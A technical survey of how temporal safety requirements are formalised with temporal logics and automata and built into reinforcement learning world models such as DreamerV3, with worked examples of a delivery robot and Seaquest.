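# Encoding temporal safety constraints in reinforcement learning world models

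## World models, episodes and requirements that extend over time

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions through trial and error. When the agent takes an action, its environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that scores the step. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must collect reward while avoiding certain outcomes, such as striking a person or running out of battery in mid-air. Many of these requirements extend over time. For example, an observer may have to watch all 30 steps to tell whether a vehicle obeyed "stop within 30 steps of the warning light". One way to handle such requirements is to write them formally and check them inside a world model, a learned probabilistic model that predicts what follows from the agent's actions.

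### States, episodes and what the agent can see

The usual mathematical description of the problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function, and a distribution $p_0$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the present state and action alone fix the odds of what comes next; the route by which the agent arrived makes no difference. The agent's behaviour is its policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability of choosing each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, which may be a crash, a finished task or a time limit. The probability of one particular episode is the product of all its choices and transitions:

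$$p(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_T)=p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The chance of a collision is the sum of this product over every episode that contains a collision. The agent controls only the $\pi$ factors, and in most applications nobody knows $P$.

Ordinary training aims to maximize expected return, a sum in which a reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount factor $\gamma$ as assuming that the interaction has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at each step. With $\gamma=0.997$, a reward 500 steps ahead keeps about 22% of its weight. This discounting is reasonable for reward but awkward for safety, because a collision at step 500 does as much damage as one at step 1.

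Often the agent cannot see the state. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees a door that could be in many different places, each requiring a different action. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that Atari games pose the same difficulty, because the agent gets the pixels on the screen but not the emulator's memory, so one picture can correspond to many underlying states. In principle the agent could maintain a belief state, which is a probability for every possible state given its past observations and actions, and update it by Bayes' rule, but Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable". Agents with world models instead learn a latent state, a compact summary of past observations and actions that the model uses to make predictions.

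### What a world model learns

Much of the safety work builds on DreamerV3, a world-model agent. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran it on more than 150 tasks, from robot locomotion to *Minecraft*, with one set of hyperparameters. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* from recorded data alone (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on DreamerV3, alongside two related agents that replace its recurrent network with other sequence models.

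At each time step $t$ the model computes the following, where $x_t$ is the observation:

- The recurrent state, $h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, carries memory forward from the previous step and the last action.
- The encoder, $z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$, compresses the new observation into a short code, using the memory as context.
- The transition predictor, $\hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t)$, guesses that same code from memory alone, without the observation.
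- Prediction heads, small networks that read the pair $(h_t,z_t)$, output the reward and a flag for whether the episode continues. A decoder reconstructs the observation.

The pair $(h_t,z_t)$ is the latent state. While the agent acts in the environment, the encoder supplies $z_t$. When the model runs without the environment, it has no observation to encode, so it takes $z_t$ from the transition predictor instead and uses it to compute the next recurrent state.

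Training samples stored sequences of real experience and minimises three losses. The prediction loss compares the reconstructed observation, predicted reward and predicted continue flag with the recorded ones. The dynamics loss trains the transition predictor to match the encoder's output distribution, using Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the gap. The representation loss moves the encoder's output towards the predictor's, which makes its codes easier to predict, and has a tenth of the dynamics loss's weight. Both distributions include 1% uniform noise, so no latent outcome has zero probability.

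Those losses give hazards no special weight, so a rare hazard that occupies a few pixels and seldom affects reward contributes very little to any of them, and the latent code may omit it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a latent state that suffices for the task from one that suffices for safety, because two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable needed to choose between safe actions. The paper's general definition of a world model therefore includes predicting a safety cost and constraint-related events as well as reward. DreamerV3 as published predicts neither the cost nor these events, so safety researchers have to add a cost head trained to predict whether a state breaks the requirement.

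### Practice in imagination

With the model in place, DreamerV3 trains two more networks, an actor (the policy) and a critic that estimates future return. Training starts from the latent state of some moment in stored experience. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state with its reward and continue flag, the actor picks again, and so on for 16 steps. The result is an imagined rollout, a sequence of future states sampled from the world model and not from the environment. Sixteen steps is short for tasks that run to thousands, so the critic stands in for everything beyond. The estimated return works backwards from the end of the rollout:

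$$R_t^\lambda=r_t+\gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)v_t+\lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\right),\qquad R_T^\lambda=v_T$$

Here $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, $c_t$ is the continue flag, and $\lambda$ controls how much the return relies on the critic's estimates rather than the longer imagined sequence. Training makes actions more likely when their return exceeds the critic's estimate.

The flag $c_t$ multiplies all future reward, so a predicted ending removes all later reward. If crashes end episodes, the agent already has some reason to avoid them. But the strength of that incentive depends on how much reward was still to come, not on how bad the crash is. Near the end of a task, or in a task that has gone badly, the agent may lose almost no reward by crashing.

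Training on imagined rollouts reduces the need for real experience, and imagined collisions hurt nobody. The drawback is model bias. Small errors compound as a rollout lengthens, and Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *World Models* how a policy can exploit them. This is worse for safety than ordinary inaccuracy. If the model misses an obstacle on one shortcut out of fifty, a policy trained in the model will tend to find that shortcut because it looks fast and safe.

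### Average cost and the chance of any harm

A simple way to encode safety is to subtract a penalty from the reward at every harmful step. A more principled method is the constrained Markov decision process, which maximises reward while keeping the expected total cost $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]$ under a limit $d$. A different requirement is to keep the probability of any harm during the episode below some $\delta$.

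Suppose two robots incur a cost of 1 for each step in contact with an obstacle. The first scrapes along something for 10 steps in every episode. The second, an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), has no contact in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Both average 10 per episode, so both meet a limit of 25, and a penalty of $w$ per step reduces each robot's average return by $10w$, whatever the value of $w$. Yet the first robot harms something in 100% of its episodes and the second in 10%. The ranking reverses when costs are averaged over each robot's worst tenth of episodes, which gives 10 for the first and 100 for the second. Which robot is worse depends on whether the first touch does the damage or the damage builds up with contact, and the average cost doesn't show this. Both robots far exceed a 1% limit on the chance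 of harm.

Tuning the penalty automatically doesn't help here. The standard Lagrangian method raises the penalty when average cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise, so two policies with the same average cost produce the same adjustment, as Tetteh and Fleming note.

The gap also appears in experiments. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. On one task, constrained policy optimisation had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Across all three tasks, the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these figures average only two to four training runs, and several of the algorithms also exceeded the limit on average, so part of the excess comes from failing to meet the mean constraint. The constrained policy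 optimisation result is clearer evidence of the gap because its mean cost was within the limit.

A limit on the expected number of harmful steps also limits the probability of a violation, but the reverse does not hold. The probability of at least one harmful step is at most the sum of the probabilities of harm at each step, which equals the expected number of harmful steps. Keeping that number under 0.01 guarantees a violation probability under 1%. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) uses the same fact to set a limit on the average fraction of safe steps, which must be at least 0.99999 for 1,000-step episodes and a 1% risk.

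A policy can satisfy the probability constraint and still violate the tightened cost limit. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe region in one episode out of 200 and stays there for 100 steps has a violation probability of 0.5%, well within what is allowed. But its expected number of harmful steps is 0.5, fifty times the tightened limit. A designer who enforces the probability through the cost limit will reject this policy and may give up reward. Chen and colleagues show that if the policy class can represent any behaviour, the lost reward for long episodes is at most about $\delta$ times the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, a measure of how hard the cost limit is to satisfy.

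Where costs really do add up, as with energy or wear, a limit on the average is the natural choice. For collisions it usually isn't, and Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, state the problem directly in terms of probability:

$$\max_\pi V_\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_\pi(\text{the episode satisfies the requirement})\ge 1-\epsilon$$

where $V_\pi$ is the expected return. The left side of the constraint is still an average of sorts. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write both kinds of limit as expected values of a function of the whole episode, a running sum in one case and a yes-or-no indicator in the other. The indicator counts a violation once, however long it lasts. To charge it step by step, the agent needs to remember whether the violation has already happened, and for "stop within 30 steps" it also needs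 a countdown. An automaton, a small machine with finitely many memory states, can supply both.

### Two uses of the model

A world model can influence safety both during training and when the agent chooses actions in the environment. During training, imagined rollouts that violate the requirement shape the policy by counting against the actions that led to the violation. After training, the agent may choose actions without using the model to predict their consequences. Hafner and colleagues sample actions from the actor with no lookahead, so any tendency to avoid violations must already be encoded in the actor's weights.

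The other moment comes just before an action takes effect, when the agent rolls the model forward from its current latent state, estimates how likely a violation is over a set number of steps, and replaces the action if the risk is too high. This mechanism is called a shield. Goodall and Belardinelli's 2023 system combines the two uses. Its learning phase trains the world model, a task policy and a separate backup policy for staying safe. In the interaction phase, the task policy acts as long as sampled rollouts look safe enough, and the backup policy takes over when they don't. The system then uses the experience from this phase to train the model further.

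An error in the world model can affect both the policy trained on it and the shield that uses it. Wang and colleagues describe a robot approaching an obstacle that has passed out of view. If the latent state no longer encodes the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path. A policy trained on that model will take the path, and a shield that uses the same model will allow it.

### From a requirement to a tested agent

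A delivery robot might be required never to touch a person and to reach a charger within 30 steps of a low-battery signal, with at most a 1% chance of breaking either rule in a 1,000-step episode.

The designer first writes the requirement precisely by choosing labels (true-or-false facts about a state, such as "contact" or "low battery") and specifying which traces (the sequences of labels that episodes produce) count as violations. The designer then builds the requirement into the world model, so that imagined rollouts include the labels and the countdown along with the predicted states. The designer uses these rollouts to estimate the chance of a violation under a given policy, and training and planning use that estimate to find a policy that delivers parcels within the limit. A shield overrides individual actions that still look too risky. It needs a threshold for each step, so the designer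 has to divide the 1% among the steps. An equal split over 1,000 steps allows 0.001% per step, which is so small that it is hard to detect by sampling. Because all of these estimates come from the model, the designer finally runs the robot in the real environment and counts how often it touches someone or reaches the charger late.

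## Writing the requirement as a formula or an automaton

A designer who writes a requirement in a formal language has to resolve its ambiguities before training starts. For example, a delivery robot might be required to "stop within two steps of every warning". One programmer might count the step on which the warning appears as the first of the two, while another might start counting at the next step. They might also disagree about whether a second warning restarts the countdown.

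A labelling function $L$ assigns to each state $s$ the set $L(s)$ of labels that are true in it, so an episode $s_0s_1s_2\dots$ produces the trace $L(s_0)L(s_1)L(s_2)\dots$. The robot's rule uses two labels, *warning* and *stopped*, so each step of the trace is one of four possible sets. In the simplest case, a requirement divides all possible traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

### Four languages

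An invariant is a condition on a single state that must hold in every state. For example, $\mathbf G\,\neg\text{contact}$ means "always, no contact". A program can check an invariant from the current labels, without any memory of earlier states.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) relates one step to another. Its formulas combine labels using "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if–then" ($\rightarrow$), along with four temporal operators. At step $t$ of a trace:

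- $\mathbf G\varphi$ ("always") is true if $\varphi$ holds at $t$ and at every later step.
- $\mathbf F\varphi$ ("eventually") is true if $\varphi$ holds at $t$ or at some later step.
- $\mathbf X\varphi$ ("next") is true if $\varphi$ holds at step $t+1$.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf U\,\psi$ ("until") is true if $\psi$ holds at $t$ or later and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.

Many papers write $\square$, $\lozenge$ and $\bigcirc$ for the first three. A deadline is shorthand for repeated use of "next": $\mathbf F^{\le 2}\varphi$ stands for $\varphi\vee\mathbf X(\varphi\vee\mathbf X\varphi)$. The robot's rule becomes

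$$\mathbf G\left(\text{warning}\rightarrow\mathbf F^{\le 2}\,\text{stopped}\right)$$

The formula means that at every step, if there is a warning, the robot is stopped at that step or at one of the next two. This answers both of the programmers' questions. The step of the warning counts as step zero, and a second warning starts its own countdown without extending the first.

The operator "until" ($\mathbf U$) expresses order. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses it in the navigation rule $\mathbf G\,\neg\text{red}\wedge(\neg\text{blue}\;\mathbf U\;\text{green})$, which requires the agent never to enter a red region and to stay out of blue regions until it has reached a green one.

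An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace, so a 1% limit on violations has to be stated separately. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) includes the limit in the formula. For example, $\mathbf P_{\ge 0.99}(\mathbf G\,\neg\text{contact})$ means that the probability of never making contact from the current state is at least 99%. This formula is true or false of a state under a given policy, so one episode is not enough to determine whether it holds.

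Labels also hide thresholds, because somebody has to decide that *stopped* means a speed below, say, 0.05 metres per second. Signal temporal logic (STL) puts measured quantities directly into the formula and times deadlines by the clock:

$$\mathbf G\left(\text{distance}<1\rightarrow\mathbf F_{[0,\,0.4]}\;\text{speed}<0.05\right)$$

Signal temporal logic (STL) can express a requirement with time limits in seconds, such as "whenever a person is less than a metre away, the speed drops below 0.05 metres per second within 0.4 seconds." If the limit were written in steps, its meaning would change with the control rate, because 0.4 seconds is two steps for a robot that makes five decisions a second and twenty steps for one that makes fifty. STL formulas also have a robustness score, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates the formula.

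### Bad prefixes

If the robot is moving when a warning appears and keeps moving for the next two steps, the trace up to that point is a bad prefix. A bad prefix is a finite sequence of label sets that no continuation can turn into an acceptable trace. A requirement is a safety property if every unacceptable trace has a bad prefix.

Safety properties include more than rules that begin with "never". The two-step rule requires the robot to act, but it is still a safety property because every failure can be detected once the deadline passes.

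A safety property is regular if a deterministic finite automaton can recognise exactly its bad prefixes. Goodall and Belardinelli define the automaton as a finite set $Q$ of memory states with a starting state, an update rule $\Delta$ that maps the current memory state and the new label set to the next memory state, and a set of accepting states. The automaton accepts bad prefixes, so reaching an accepting state means the property has already been violated. From then on the automaton stays in accepting states, because every extension of a bad prefix is also bad.

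### Turning the robot's rule into an automaton

One way to build the automaton is to work out, after each step, what the robot still owes. At the start it owes only the general rule. If a warning comes while it is moving, it also owes a stop within the next two steps. After one more step of moving, it owes a stop at the very next step, and if it misses that one, no future behaviour can meet the obligation. Stopping before then clears the debt. There are four distinct debts, so the automaton has four memory states:

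| Memory state | If the robot is stopped | If it is moving and there is a warning | If it is moving and there is no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (start) | Clear | Two steps left | Clear |
| Two steps left | Clear | One step left | One step left |
| One step left | Clear | Violated | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A second warning during the countdown adds no new constraint, because any stop that meets the older deadline also meets the newer one. The automaton therefore only has to track the oldest unanswered warning.

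Suppose a seven-step trace has the labels none, *warning*, none, *stopped*, *warning*, *warning* and none. The memory moves through Clear, Two steps left, One step left, Clear, Two steps left, One step left and Violated. The full trace is a bad prefix, but the first six steps are not, because a stop at the seventh would have met the rule.

Longer deadlines need more memory. With this construction a deadline of $k$ steps takes $k+2$ memory states. Goodall and Belardinelli tested a rule of the same form on *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen:

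$$\mathbf G\left(\text{diver}\rightarrow\mathbf F^{\le 30}\,\text{surface}\right)$$

After picking up a diver, the submarine must surface within 30 steps. The reported automaton for this requirement has 31 states. The construction above gives 32, or 31 if the pickup counts as the first of the 30 steps. Two unrelated 30-step deadlines would need nearly a thousand states, one for each combination of the two countdowns.

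Their other *Seaquest* rule looks more complicated but needs only 5 states, since it contains nothing to count:

$$\mathbf G\left((\text{surface}\wedge\mathbf X\,\neg\text{surface})\rightarrow\mathbf G(\text{surface}\rightarrow\text{diver})\right)\wedge\mathbf G\,\neg\text{out-of-oxygen}\wedge\mathbf G\,\neg\text{hit}$$

The submarine is meant to surface only with a diver aboard, never run out of oxygen and never get hit. The first condition applies only once the submarine has left the surface, presumably to exempt the start of the game. Five memory states are enough to track this condition: not yet at the surface, at the surface with a diver, at the surface without one, dived, and violated.

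Read strictly, though, the formula has a small error. "Always" includes the present step, so the inner $\mathbf G$ already applies at the last step before the dive, when the submarine is still at the surface. A submarine that starts at the surface with no diver would therefore violate the rule on its first dive. Replacing the inner $\mathbf G$ with $\mathbf X\mathbf G$ fixes this and reduces the automaton to four states. The experiments probably did not count first dives as violations in this way, because even an unconstrained DreamerV3 agent had a low violation rate on this rule. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute that low rate to the rule being close to good play. The deadline rule is therefore the more informative test. On both rules, their method collected more reward than the comparison methods while keeping violations low.

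### "Eventually" without a deadline

Without its deadline, the robot's rule becomes $\mathbf G(\text{warning}\rightarrow\mathbf F\,\text{stopped})$. This rule has no bad prefixes, because after any finite trace the robot could still stop later. An automaton of the kind above would therefore never detect a violation.

Learning such a rule from data is harder still. Suppose that one action reaches a charger with a chance of one in a billion per attempt, and another action never reaches it. An agent that repeats the first action forever will reach the charger with certainty, yet there is a 99.9% chance that a million attempts at each action would show no difference between them. No fixed number of attempts is enough for every environment, because the probability could always be smaller. A 30-step deadline solves this problem, because the first action then succeeds with a probability of about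 0.000003%, and an agent that treats this as zero loses almost nothing.

A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning algorithm for an LTL formula must, with high probability, find a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is close to the best possible, using a reasonable number of samples in every environment. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2022) proves that such an algorithm exists if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true. This limit applies even to algorithms that can query a simulator of the environment.

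"Always" has the same limit. If each step carries a one-in-a-billion chance of contact, contact is certain in an endless run, but a million steps will probably not reveal it. A finite trace can show that a robot has violated $\mathbf G\,\neg\text{contact}$, but not that it never will. Any requirement on an episode of fixed length, such as "no contact in 1,000 steps", is finitary.

Several methods keep the objective unbounded, but each has a drawback. An algorithm can offer PAC guarantees if it is given certain facts about the environment, such as the smallest transition probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) notes that these facts are usually unknown, and develops a method for "eventually reach the goal" that learns an optimal policy in the limit, which is a weaker guarantee. Many other methods train on a substitute objective derived from the formula. According to *Computably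 Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), these substitutes add tuning parameters, and their best policy becomes the best policy for the formula only as those parameters approach a limit that no actual setting reaches.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) recommends discounted logics, which can express much of what LTL can and are PAC-learnable. Their drawback for safety is that a collision late in the episode counts for less, as it does with discounted reward.

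For safety properties, finite automata are strictly more expressive than LTL. Every LTL safety formula has an equivalent automaton, but some automata have no equivalent LTL formula. For example, an automaton can express "be at the depot on every second step, and anywhere in between" by alternating between two memory states, but LTL can't express "every second step" without also restricting the steps in between. A designer who limits the requirement to safety properties can therefore work with automata directly without losing expressiveness. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls finite automata strictly weaker than LTL because they express only finite-horizon properties. That is a fair description for objectives such as "keep returning to the charger forever", but not for safety properties.

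### Probability statements inside probability statements

PCTL allows one probability statement to contain another. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, a method for enforcing such formulas, use this one as a test case:

$$\mathbf P_{\ge 0.9}\left(\mathbf G\;\mathbf P_{\ge 0.6}(\mathbf G\,\neg\text{unsafe})\right)$$

The inner statement is true in a state if the agent, following its current policy, has at least a 60% chance of staying safe forever. An operator might want a human to take over in states where it is false. The whole formula requires that, with probability at least 90%, the agent never enters such a state. A flat formula such as $\mathbf P_{\ge 0.6}(\mathbf G\,\neg\text{unsafe})$ limits the risk measured from the start of the episode, while the nested one also limits how high that risk may rise later.

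The formula belongs to Continuing PCTL (CPCTL), a restricted language that Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, introduced. Its grammar is short:

$$\Phi::=a\;\mid\;\neg a\;\mid\;\Phi_1\wedge\Phi_2\;\mid\;\mathbf P_{\ge q}\left(\Phi_1\,\mathbf W\,(\Phi_1\wedge\Phi_2)\right)$$

Here $a$ is a label and $\mathbf W$ is "weak until". The left-hand condition must hold until the right-hand one does, or forever if the right-hand one never does. "Always" is the special case where the right-hand condition can never hold. In the "continuing" form, the left-hand condition must still hold at the moment of release. The grammar has no "or", no "next" and no way to write "eventually". With these restrictions, Ohlmann and colleagues have an algorithm that finds a policy satisfying the formula whenever some policy can do so with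 some slack on every threshold, provided the environment's dynamics are known. For some logics only slightly more expressive than PCTL, the same problem is undecidable when policies may use their full history.

Ohlmann and colleagues also prove that some nested formulas have no flat equivalent, and give an example in which the nested and flat versions favour different behaviour. An agent chooses between two routes, and both thresholds in its formula are 7/12, about 58%:

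- The first route is safe forever in half of all runs. In the other half it leads to a state where the agent has a 50% chance of harm. Its overall chance of safety is 75%.
- The second route leads to permanent safety with probability 2/3 and directly to harm with probability 1/3, so its overall chance of safety is 67%.

The first route fails the nested formula. Half of its runs pass through the 50% state, which is below the inner threshold, so the probability of avoiding all such states is 50%. The second route passes with 67%, because only the runs that end in harm enter a state below the threshold. The nested formula therefore rules out the route that causes less harm and accepts the one on which a human would have no time to step in, even though Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest human takeover as a use for these formulas. Adding a flat limit, which CPCTL permits through "and", would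 limit total harm as well.

### When nobody can write the formula

An experienced operator may handle a machine safely without being able to state the rule. ILCL, a method from Cho and colleagues, tries to recover the rule from demonstrations by alternating between two steps. First, a genetic algorithm swaps and mutates parts of candidate formulas, looking for one that every demonstration satisfies and that as many of the learner's earlier episodes as possible violate. Then the learner trains a policy to collect as much reward as it can without breaking that formula, and the genetic algorithm uses the new episodes in its next search. The method assumes that if the learner finds a high-reward shortcut that no expert took, some rule probably forbids it.

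They used 20 demonstrations for each of two navigation rules, and 100 each for wiping a surface and inserting a peg into a shallow hole. To measure errors in the formulas separately from errors in training, they took 1,000 episodes that fully satisfied a learned formula and checked them against the true one. For the rule "avoid red, and avoid blue until you reach green", 1.3% of the episodes violated the true formula. The rate was 0% for wiping and 11.2% for the peg task.

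The worst result, 18.5%, came from the rule "visit red, then green, then blue". ILCL produced the formula

$$(\mathbf F\,\text{blue}\;\mathbf U\;\text{green})\;\mathbf U\;\text{red}$$

which looks plausible but has a gap. An episode that begins in the red region satisfies it immediately, even if the agent never visits green or blue. The learned distance thresholds were within 0.001 of the true ones, while the average shortfall was 0.035, so the error lies in the formula's structure.

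Performance also dropped when Cho and colleagues trained new policies under the learned rules in unfamiliar settings. In the peg task, 63.3% of episodes violated the true rule, though mostly by small margins. They attribute this partly to the training method, which treats the constraint as a penalty. The comparison methods, most of which learn no temporal structure, violated the rules in more than 85.9% of episodes on every task but one.

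ILCL still depends on human choices. Cho and colleagues supplied the measurements that appear in the true rules, which is much of the work of choosing labels. The scoring is also brittle. A formula scores zero if any demonstration violates it, so one careless demonstration would eliminate the correct rule.

People can also judge behaviour that they cannot describe or demonstrate. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) collected such judgements for a simulated racing car without putting the car at risk. They trained a world model on 600 recorded episodes. A person then drove inside the model for ten half-minute episodes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose, and compared 500 pairs of 20-step clips from those drives. The person said whether each clip was safe, and stated a preference between the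 two clips in a pair only if both were safe.

The answers train a reward model $\hat r$. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

$$p=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

The target for $p$ is 1 if only the first clip is safe, 0.75 if both are safe and the person prefers the first, and 0.5 if both are unsafe. The method therefore does not learn which of two unsafe clips is worse. A target of 0.75 moves the reward gap towards $\ln 3\approx1.1$, whereas a target of 1 keeps widening it, so safety judgements can outweigh preferences about speed.

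Answering the questions took about 66 minutes, compared with 62 for plain preferences. Over ten test drives the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain preferences, but it also earned significantly less reward than the version that allowed "equally good" as an answer. Kazantzidis and colleagues then corrupted some of the answers. Randomising 60% of the answers about two safe clips had little effect, but the method failed once more than 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong. That may be tolerable in this task, since a second person disagreed with the first on only about 2% of the questions involving an unsafe clip.

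The method produces a reward function, though, not a formula that anyone can read or turn into an automaton. The paper's theorem that safety takes priority is based on the size of the training gradients and does not bound the violation probability. The method also could not easily teach a 30-step deadline from 20-step clips.

Language models might help write formulas as well. Delgrange proposes a loop in which a language model drafts temporal-logic formulas and a program describing the environment, a verifier looks for inconsistencies, and the model revises its draft. If a warehouse corridor is blocked, for example, the model would rewrite a delivery robot's requirement to match. Delgrange reports no experiments. A verifier that checks a program against a formula cannot detect that the formula itself differs from what the warehouse's owner wanted.

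### How a formula can miss its purpose

A formula covers only the events that its labels describe. The 30-step *Seaquest* rule has no labels for oxygen or enemies, so the submarine can run out of oxygen or get hit without violating it. If the delivery robot's *stopped* label comes from its wheel sensors, the robot can obey the rule while its mechanical arm is still swinging. Label errors cause similar failures. If the camera misses a warning light, the trace contains no warning, so the rule does not require the robot to stop.

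An "if–then" rule is also true whenever its "if" part never happens, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. A robot that never meets a warning satisfies $\mathbf G(\text{warning}\rightarrow\mathbf F^{\le2}\,\text{stopped})$, so 1,000 test episodes without a warning provide no evidence about whether it would stop. Training can make this worse because, if stopping reduces reward, the agent may learn to point its camera away from warning lights. Reporting the frequency of warnings alongside the violation rate helps expose both problems.

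The two-step rule has another loophole. Suppose the warning light stays on. The robot can move for two steps, stop for one, and repeat this indefinitely. The automaton goes from Clear to Two steps left to One step left and back to Clear, and never reaches Violated, although the robot is moving two thirds of the time under a continuous warning. The rule requires a stop but does not require the robot to stay stopped. A label for the all-clear signal fixes this:

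$$\mathbf G\left(\text{warning}\rightarrow\mathbf F^{\le 2}(\text{stopped}\;\mathbf W\;\text{all-clear})\right)$$

Now the robot must stop within two steps and stay stopped until the all-clear. If the all-clear comes within those two steps, the robot does not have to stop at all. The designer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Deadlines also become ambiguous at the end of an episode. If a *Seaquest* episode ends 20 steps after the submarine picks up a diver, the trace contains no bad prefix, so the automaton never reaches its violated state. An agent could therefore escape a deadline by ending the episode, even by crashing. Counting every unfinished countdown as a violation prevents this but penalises agents that ran out of time. When a time limit ends the episode, the designer can instead let it run for another 30 steps without reward, long enough for every open deadline to be met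 or missed.

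## Building the requirement into the learned model

An automaton checks a trace one set of labels at a time, after the labels arrive. An agent that trains or plans in imagination has to predict how the automaton's state will change along with the environment, so its model has to include both. For an environment with finitely many states, the standard way to combine them is the product construction.

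### Pairing each state with the automaton's memory

A product state $(s,q)$ pairs the environment state $s$ with the automaton's current memory state $q$. When the agent takes action $a$, the environment moves to $s'$ with its usual probability. The automaton then reads the labels of $s'$ and updates its memory:

$$P^\otimes\big((s',q')\mid(s,q),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if }q'=\Delta(q,L(s'))\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

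The automaton reads the labels of the starting state $s_0$ before the agent acts, so an episode begins in $(s_0,\Delta(q_0,L(s_0)))$, where $q_0$ is the automaton's starting state. A product state counts as unsafe if its automaton state is a violated state.

The update rule $\Delta$ involves no chance, so each path through the environment corresponds to exactly one path through the product, with the same probability. The trace has a bad prefix exactly when the product path reaches an unsafe state. Therefore, for any policy $\pi$,

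$$\Pr_\pi(\text{the trace satisfies the requirement})=1-\Pr_\pi(\text{the product path reaches an unsafe state})$$

This turns a requirement on whole histories into a requirement to avoid a set of states. If the agent then incurs a cost of 1 on the step that enters the unsafe set and none afterwards, its expected total cost equals its probability of violating the requirement.

Take the rule that the delivery robot must stop within two steps of every warning, and suppose the warning light only ever flashes for one step at a time. At each step the robot either drives or brakes. The floor is slippery, so braking stops a moving robot with a probability of only 90%. The environment has four states (moving or stopped, light on or off) and the automaton has four, which makes 16 pairs. Many of them never occur. For example, stopping clears the debt, so a stopped robot never has a countdown running.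 There are three product states in which the robot is moving and has not broken the rule:

| Product state | If the robot drives | If the robot brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, light off, Clear | Moving; Two steps left if the light flashes, otherwise Clear | 90%: stopped, Clear. 10%: same as driving |
| Moving, light on, Two steps left | Moving, light off, One step left | 90%: stopped, Clear. 10%: moving, light off, One step left |
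| Moving, light off, One step left | Violated | 90%: stopped, Clear. 10%: Violated |

A robot that brakes whenever a countdown is running violates the rule after 1% of the warnings it gets while moving, because the brakes have to fail twice. The top and bottom rows of the table have the same environment state, moving with the light off, so a policy that is given only the environment state has to treat them alike. If it drives whenever the light is off, it brakes only once per warning and violates the rule 10% of the time. If it brakes whenever the light is off, it delivers very few parcels. A policy that is given the product state can brake when a countdown is running and drive when none is.

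The robot's fuller requirement was that it never touch a person and that it reach a charger within 30 steps of a low-battery signal. Tracking the charging deadline takes 32 memory states. The ban on contact adds none, because contact causes a transition to Violated from any memory state. A warehouse model with 1,000 environment states therefore has at most 32,000 product states.

The agent doesn't have to relearn the environment's dynamics for each memory state, because $P$ is the same for all of them and the designer already knows $\Delta$. The agent can therefore use one real transition from $s$ to $s'$ to work out what would have happened from every memory state. Goodall and Belardinelli reuse transitions this way in RECREG, their 2026 method. Its version for small environments builds the product explicitly. One of their grid worlds has 225 cells and a rule with a 22-state automaton, which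 makes 4,950 product states. When they turned off this reuse in a test on that grid, the agent learned more slowly and reached a low safety probability.

### Cost heads

A robot with a camera has only a latent state, not a list of states that can be paired. The labelling function $L$ doesn't apply to latent states, so somebody has to label the recorded experience, and the model has to learn to predict the consequences of those labels.

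Approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), the 2023 system from Goodall and Belardinelli, does this with a cost head, an extra network that reads DreamerV3's latent state $(h_t,z_t)$ in the same way as the reward head. Its training target is

$$c_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{if the labels of }s_t\text{ satisfy the safety formula}\\C&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Once the head is trained, an imagined rollout comes with a predicted cost at every step and needs no labels.

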